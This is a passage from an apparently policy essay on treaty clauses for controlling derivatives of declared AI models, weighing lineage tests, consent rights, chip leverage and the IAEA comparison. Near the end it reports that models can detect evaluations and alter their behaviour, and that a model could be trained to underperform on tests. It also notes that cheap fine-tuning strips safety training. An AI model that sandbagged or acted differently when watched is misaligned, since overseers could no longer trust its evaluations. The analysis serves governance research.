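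Merging may fall outside the draft, because averaging two sets of weights does not "optimize" them in the sense its definition uses. A distilled student counts as a new model with its own compute limit, no matter how capable its teacher is. Inspectors would still have some control over larger students, because training runs above 10^22 FLOP may use only approved techniques.

These gaps exist partly because the draft is meant to prevent superintelligence, not to keep existing models out of military hands. Scher and colleagues count between 50 and 100 models that had passed 10^24 FLOP by mid-2025, many of them with published weights. They accept that nobody can stop people from using those models, but think a treaty could prevent large modifications.

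Other drafts also rely on compute. *An international treaty to implement a global compute cap* (2023) borrows principles from the Non-Proliferation Treaty and the Chemical Weapons Convention for a moratorium on dangerous AI development. MIRI's *Summary* (May 2026) keeps the compute thresholds of the 2025 draft.

The MIRI draft's article on chips is its closest counterpart to a nuclear supply agreement. It bars states from transferring AI chips without the coalition's authorization, which only other members can normally expect. But the right to authorize transfers belongs to the coalition, not the supplier, and the draft has no equivalent for model weights. A comparison with Section 123 agreements therefore has to combine nuclear law with AI proposals that had a different aim.

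### Five premises

The argument for a derivative clause depends on five premises:

1. A derivative keeps what made its source worth controlling.
2. Inspectors can show descent well enough to act on it.
3. Somebody has the standing and the leverage to refuse consent.
4. Making a derivative is easier than building an equal model independently.
5. The burden is bearable, given how many derivatives exist.

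### What a derivative keeps

Plutonium is under safeguards because it is dangerous in itself, whatever uranium it came from. A fine-tuned model would come under a treaty mainly for what it inherits, which is usually a great deal because fine-tuning changes the weights only slightly. But it can lose the safety training that made the original acceptable. *The Open-Weight Paradox* (Gomes, 2026) cites an experiment in which ten training examples, costing less than $0.20, compromised that training. Reprocessing similarly separates plutonium from the radioactive waste that protects it, but requires a large industrial plant.

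A model's descent from a declared model can still be a poor guide to how dangerous it is. An inspector would have little interest in a model that a company has fine-tuned to sort invoices, and DeepSeek's smallest distilled model kept only part of its teacher's ability. But when a model contains declared weights, an ability that seems lost may only be hidden. Researchers have recovered most of the knowledge that "unlearning" was supposed to remove. A treaty could therefore reasonably presume that such a model keeps its parent's abilities until its owner shows otherwise.

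That answer does not work for a student model trained from its own random weights, because the student may never have had the ability. The premise is therefore sound for fine-tunes and most merges, but students would need testing before the full duties applied.

### Proving descent

Lineage tests are strong when inspectors have the weights, weaker when they have only the outputs, and often useless for detecting distillation. A government with a secret model would presumably offer neither. But inspectors need less evidence to demand access than to accuse a state of a breach, and even a modest test can be useful when combined with other information.

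Take the earlier example of a test that detects 85 percent of derivatives and wrongly flags 1 percent of other models. In mass screening, most of its flags were false. If a whistleblower's report has already raised the probability for a particular model to one in ten, a positive result raises it to

0.1 × 0.85 ÷ (0.1 × 0.85 + 0.9 × 0.01) ≈ 90 percent.

That would justify an inspection, and comparing the weights could then settle whether the suspected model derives from a declared one. The MIRI draft provides for "challenge inspections" of suspected sites, with access within 24 hours. It also protects whistleblowers and offers them asylum. But each inspection needs the consensus of an executive council whose first members are the United States and China, so either could block an inspection of itself.

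A model's descent from a declared model can therefore be proved when the state cooperates or other governments can make it open the site. A treaty could help by making refusal to open the site a breach in itself.

### Standing and leverage

Three kinds of body could hold a right to refuse consent, and each has a different weakness.

| Holder | Basis for the right | Leverage | Weakness |
|---|---|---|---|
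| Supplier state | It allowed the export of the weights or chips | Future chips, trade and military protection | It may put good relations first |
| Developer | It owns or licenses the weights | Updates and access to its servers | It has little power over a foreign military |
| International agency | States gave it the right by treaty | Approval of chips or training runs | Powerful members may block it |

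Meta's experience with Llama suggests that all three could have the right and still be unable to use it once a recipient has the weights.

The recipient still needs chips, which give suppliers more leverage than the weights do. Belfield notes that the dual-use goods on the nuclear suppliers' list each have between 6 and 59 manufacturers worldwide, whereas many steps in the AI chip supply chain have only one to three. Chips also have a working life of only a few years, so a customer has to keep buying them. A supplier could also provide the model only in data centers with slow connections between groups of chips. Scher and Thiergart consider this a promising way to let chips run models while preventing them from being used together for efficient training.

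Smugglers can evade chip controls, however. Gomes cites a US case against a network that smuggled at least $160 million worth of controlled Nvidia chips in about eight months. Small fine-tunes also need so few chips that a supplier could hardly withhold enough to prevent them. Suppliers therefore have leverage over models on their own servers and over large training runs, but little over small fine-tunes of weights that have already left those servers.

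### Copying or building independently

If a state could build an equally capable model from scratch as easily as it could fine-tune a declared one, a derivative clause would only change which of the two it did. At present fine-tuning is much easier, and the example fine-tune uses a thousandth of the compute used to train its base model.

That advantage shrinks as training methods improve. Scher and colleagues use an estimate that the compute needed to reach a given level of ability falls by a factor of three each year. At that rate, a model that takes 10^26 FLOP to train today would take about 10^25 in two years and 10^23 in a little over six. If the requirement fell sixfold each year, it would reach 10^23 in less than four.

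A military may not have to wait even that long, because it can start from a model someone else has published. *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI* (Finke, 2026) assumes that American models are about seven months ahead of Chinese ones. If the best Chinese models are public, a derivative clause on an American model protects a lead of only months.

A lead of a few months could still matter if the leading model has a dangerous new ability, such as finding ways into well-defended computer networks, and defenders need the time. The clause would then have to take effect quickly, because a supplier that spent six months negotiating consent terms would have used up most of the lead it wanted to protect.

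### The number of derivatives

Hugging Face hosted more than two million public models by 2025, according to figures that Gomes cites. Many are not derivatives, and the total excludes models that companies keep private. But Alibaba said in 2025 that developers had made more than 100,000 derivatives of its Qwen models alone. If each inspector checked one derivative a day and worked 200 days a year, checking 100,000 would take 500 inspectors a year.

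Gomes also argues that strict limits on access could make oversight worse. Without a supervised alternative, developers may turn to smuggled chips, foreign providers and informal channels. Oversight under a treaty could then focus on hospitals that file reports and miss the users of greatest concern.

Reporting is less work for closed models, because customers usually fine-tune them on the developer's own servers. One developer could report thousands of derivatives in a single file. Regulators can also reserve the heaviest duties for a few models, as the EU's AI Act does. *Studying AI Act Mentions* (2026) notes that the Act's rules on systemic risk apply only to a small number of the most capable models, while free open-source models below that level need only a copyright policy and a summary of their training data.

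A treaty could not use compute alone to decide which derivatives to exempt, because removing a model's safeguards takes so little compute. It would also have to consider who is using the derivative and for what. Even then, the burden would be bearable only if the treaty exempted nearly all civilian derivatives, and some of those would be dangerous.

### States that trained the model themselves

A consent right applies only if someone supplied the model. If a state trained its model at home, no foreign government has a claim to the weights.

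Many such states would still depend on foreign chips. A supplier could sell them on the condition that it holds consent rights over any model trained on them and, through the derivative clause, any later version of that model. The United States claims a similar right over plutonium that a customer produces in an American-supplied reactor, even when the customer used its own uranium.

This leaves the countries that can supply their own chips, above all the United States and increasingly China, which also train the most capable models. The MIRI draft gives a rival the consent right that a supplier would otherwise hold, because inspectors from both countries must approve every permitted run above 10^22 FLOP. Each country has some reason to be fair, since the other can retaliate by refusing its runs.

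Either military seems unlikely to accept this for a model trained on its targeting reports. Arms control treaties have usually limited the number or type of weapons and let each side inspect the other, without giving either side a veto over the other's individual projects. A more realistic rule for these states would require notice and some inspection, but not consent. The states with the strongest models would then have the lightest obligations, much as the five nuclear-weapon states do under the Non-Proliferation Treaty.

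### A possible clause

A clause that took account of these objections might read as follows, with numbers that negotiators would have to settle:

1. The duties on declared weights apply to any model that a person makes by training, merging, compressing or otherwise changing them. They also apply to any model trained on answers that its developer obtained from a declared model for that purpose, and to all later generations.
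2. A civilian derivative is exempt if it keeps the declared model's safeguards or if its maker started from published weights and used less than 10^22 FLOP in total. No exemption covers a model that a military or intelligence service makes or uses.
3. A state must notify the agency 30 days before anyone under its jurisdiction makes a derivative that is not exempt. The notice must identify the starting weights, the purpose, the compute and the location. The state must report the hash of the finished model.
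4. A state that received the weights or the training chips from another state needs that state's consent to use a derivative for military purposes, remove its safeguards or send it abroad. The supplier may approve categories of use in advance for up to two years.
5. The duties on each model end when the agency determines that it no longer has a dangerous ability that public models lack. Leaving the treaty does not end them.

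The words "for that purpose" in paragraph 1 protect developers whose training data happens to include a declared model's answers collected from the web. They also require inspectors to prove intent, unless the treaty adds a presumption of intent for developers who had access to the model.

Paragraph 2 depends partly on what a change does to the model. *Defining AI Models and AI Systems* (2026) describes a similar proposal by Hacker and Holweg, who class minor fine-tuning as an insubstantial modification but jailbreaking as a substantial one, even though it may take almost no compute. Published weights are exempt because they have too many derivatives to track, but the exemption would let a hobbyist remove the safeguards from a public model without telling anyone.

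The two-year limit in paragraph 4 addresses the main complaint about Japan's 30-year consent, which was that nobody could judge the risk so far ahead. Two years is still a long time in AI, so the supplier would need a right to suspend its consent sooner.

Paragraph 5 leaves the precise test to the agency. Finke examined arms control and environmental treaties and found none with specific criteria for ending the treaty entirely. He recommends a fixed initial period, after which a new organization would set the conditions for relaxing limits on AI. The same approach could work for individual models, though states would sign without knowing exactly when their duties would end.

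The last sentence of the clause has the same weakness as the survival clauses in US nuclear agreements, since the duty would continue but inspectors might lose their access. The MIRI draft deals with this by requiring a departing state to give up or disable its large chip clusters during a 12-month notice period, though a state that has decided to leave may well refuse.

### The secret fine-tune

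Under this clause, the military fine-tune is clearly a derivative and is not exempt. The state must give notice and, if another country supplied the weights or the chips, obtain consent. It cannot argue, as India did about its nuclear test, that the agreement left the key term undefined.

But the state in the example keeps the model secret, and it could do the work on chips that inspectors do not monitor. The MIRI draft allows anyone to keep up to 16 Nvidia H100 chips, or their equivalent, outside declared facilities. By the draft's figures, such a cluster can perform 10^22 operations in about a week, so it could complete the military's run in about 75 days. A trillion weights would nearly fill the chips' memory, so the engineers would probably have to leave most of the weights unchanged and train a small set of added ones.

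The military could also use one of its own data centers. The MIRI draft gives foreign inspectors less physical access to sites that are sensitive for national security. Governments probably wouldn't sign otherwise, but this makes those sites the natural place to fine-tune a model in secret.

Discovery would therefore depend mostly on people, such as an insider or a foreign intelligence service, exposing the model. Suppose the chance of this is 10 percent each year. The chance of exposure is then 19 percent within two years and 41 percent within five. If the duty on the model ended after two years, about four in five breaches would stay hidden until the duty had expired.

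The clause would still change what happens after a project is exposed. An insider would know that the project was illegal, other governments would have grounds to demand an inspection, and a supplier could stop selling chips without first arguing about what the state had promised.

### Inventory and capability

A treaty could avoid having to determine whether a model derives from a declared one by covering every model a state holds, or every model that tests show to have dangerous abilities.

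| Basis for the duty | What inspectors must establish | Is the military fine-tune covered? |
|---|---|---|
| Descent from declared weights | Which model it came from | Yes |
| All models in the state | That the state has it and did not declare it | Yes, if military models are included |
| Tested capability | What it can do | Only if it passes the capability threshold |

Violations would be simplest to prove under a full inventory of models, because an undeclared model would be a violation whatever its origin. To be practical, the inventory would have to exclude models below a certain size, but size is a poor measure of ability, as DeepSeek's distilled models showed.

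A larger obstacle is that the inventory would have to include military models. Comprehensive nuclear safeguards apply only to peaceful activities, so they offer no precedent for including them. Governments might accept a list of hashes that revealed nothing about the models, but inspectors could not tell whether such a list was complete.

Capability is closest to what governments worry about. Scher and colleagues would prefer to base their limits on it, but they say nobody can confidently predict a new model's capabilities before training. Inspectors can test them after training, provided they have the right model. Scher and Thiergart describe secure hardware that runs only code both sides have approved and could show that the tested weights match those in use without revealing them. They doubt that current chips are secure enough against a determined state.

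The model may also distort the result. *From Disclosure to Self-Referential Opacity* (Rost, 2026) points out that recent models can detect an evaluation and change their behavior, and that full access to the weights and training logs does not solve this. A state could train a model to do badly on the test, and a general test might miss a model that is dangerous only at the task the state's military trained it for.

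Descent and capability work better as criteria when they are used together. If inspectors know that a model came from a declared one, they know which abilities to look for and can treat an unexpectedly low score as suspicious. If the derivative really has lost those abilities, the agency can release it from the treaty's duties. Testing would also limit the harm from a mistaken finding of descent, since an independent model without dangerous abilities would soon be released too.

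### The dispute over the IAEA comparison

An IAEA for AI has prominent supporters. Digital Journal's *Candidate for UN chief calls for AI regulation akin to nuclear weapons* (2026) reports that in September 2026 a candidate for UN secretary-general called for AI to be regulated along nuclear lines. Gomes argues for an international institution "functionally analogous, though not identical," to the IAEA. But Lenta.ru's *Возможность создания аналога МАГАТЭ в сфере ИИ оценили* (2026) reports that Vadim Kozyulin, a researcher at the Russian foreign ministry's Diplomatic Academy, considers such an agency unlikely because the spread of AI is so hard to control.

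The deeper objection is that software has no material balance. Nuclear inspectors can calculate

material unaccounted for = opening stock + receipts − shipments − closing stock.

If a plant starts with 100 kilograms of plutonium, receives 20, ships 30 and has 82 left, it has to explain the missing 8 kilograms, which is one significant quantity. If a data center starts with one copy of a model, records no receipts or shipments, and still has that copy at the end, the same calculation gives zero, however many secret copies the operator has made.

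Supporters can reply that inspectors should count chips instead. A chip can be in only one place, and counting serial numbers avoids the measurement errors that affect plutonium accounts. Nuclear inspectors have also never relied on the material balance alone, since they use seals, cameras and environmental samples. *A Model for Governing the AI Frontier (Part II)* (Martin and Kelly, 2026) likewise argues that governments can constrain the development of frontier AI in ways that others can verify and audit.

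This is a good reply for the largest training runs, which need thousands of chips for months. Belfield acknowledges that his proposals would be much less compelling if better algorithms or training spread across many sites made such concentrations of chips unnecessary. Small derivatives already don't need them. A data center with 20,000 chips could lose 16, or 0.08 percent, and those 16 could carry out the military fine-tune.

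Some supporters are careful about how much the precedent proves. Aaron Scher, who co-wrote the MIRI draft, says in *What Would it Take to Stop the Development of Superintelligence?* that governments have done similar things before, but this does not make an AI treaty routine. The draft uses precedents to show that its measures are feasible, not that they would work.

Supporters and critics of the comparison are partly talking about different things. Supporters are thinking of a few large facilities full of scarce equipment, which the IAEA's methods suit fairly well, while critics are thinking of the finished model, which anyone who has it can copy. A derivative clause deals mainly with finished models, so the critics' objection applies more strongly to it than to a limit on new training runs. The control of enrichment know-how, which also has no material balance, is a closer nuclear parallel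 to such a clause.
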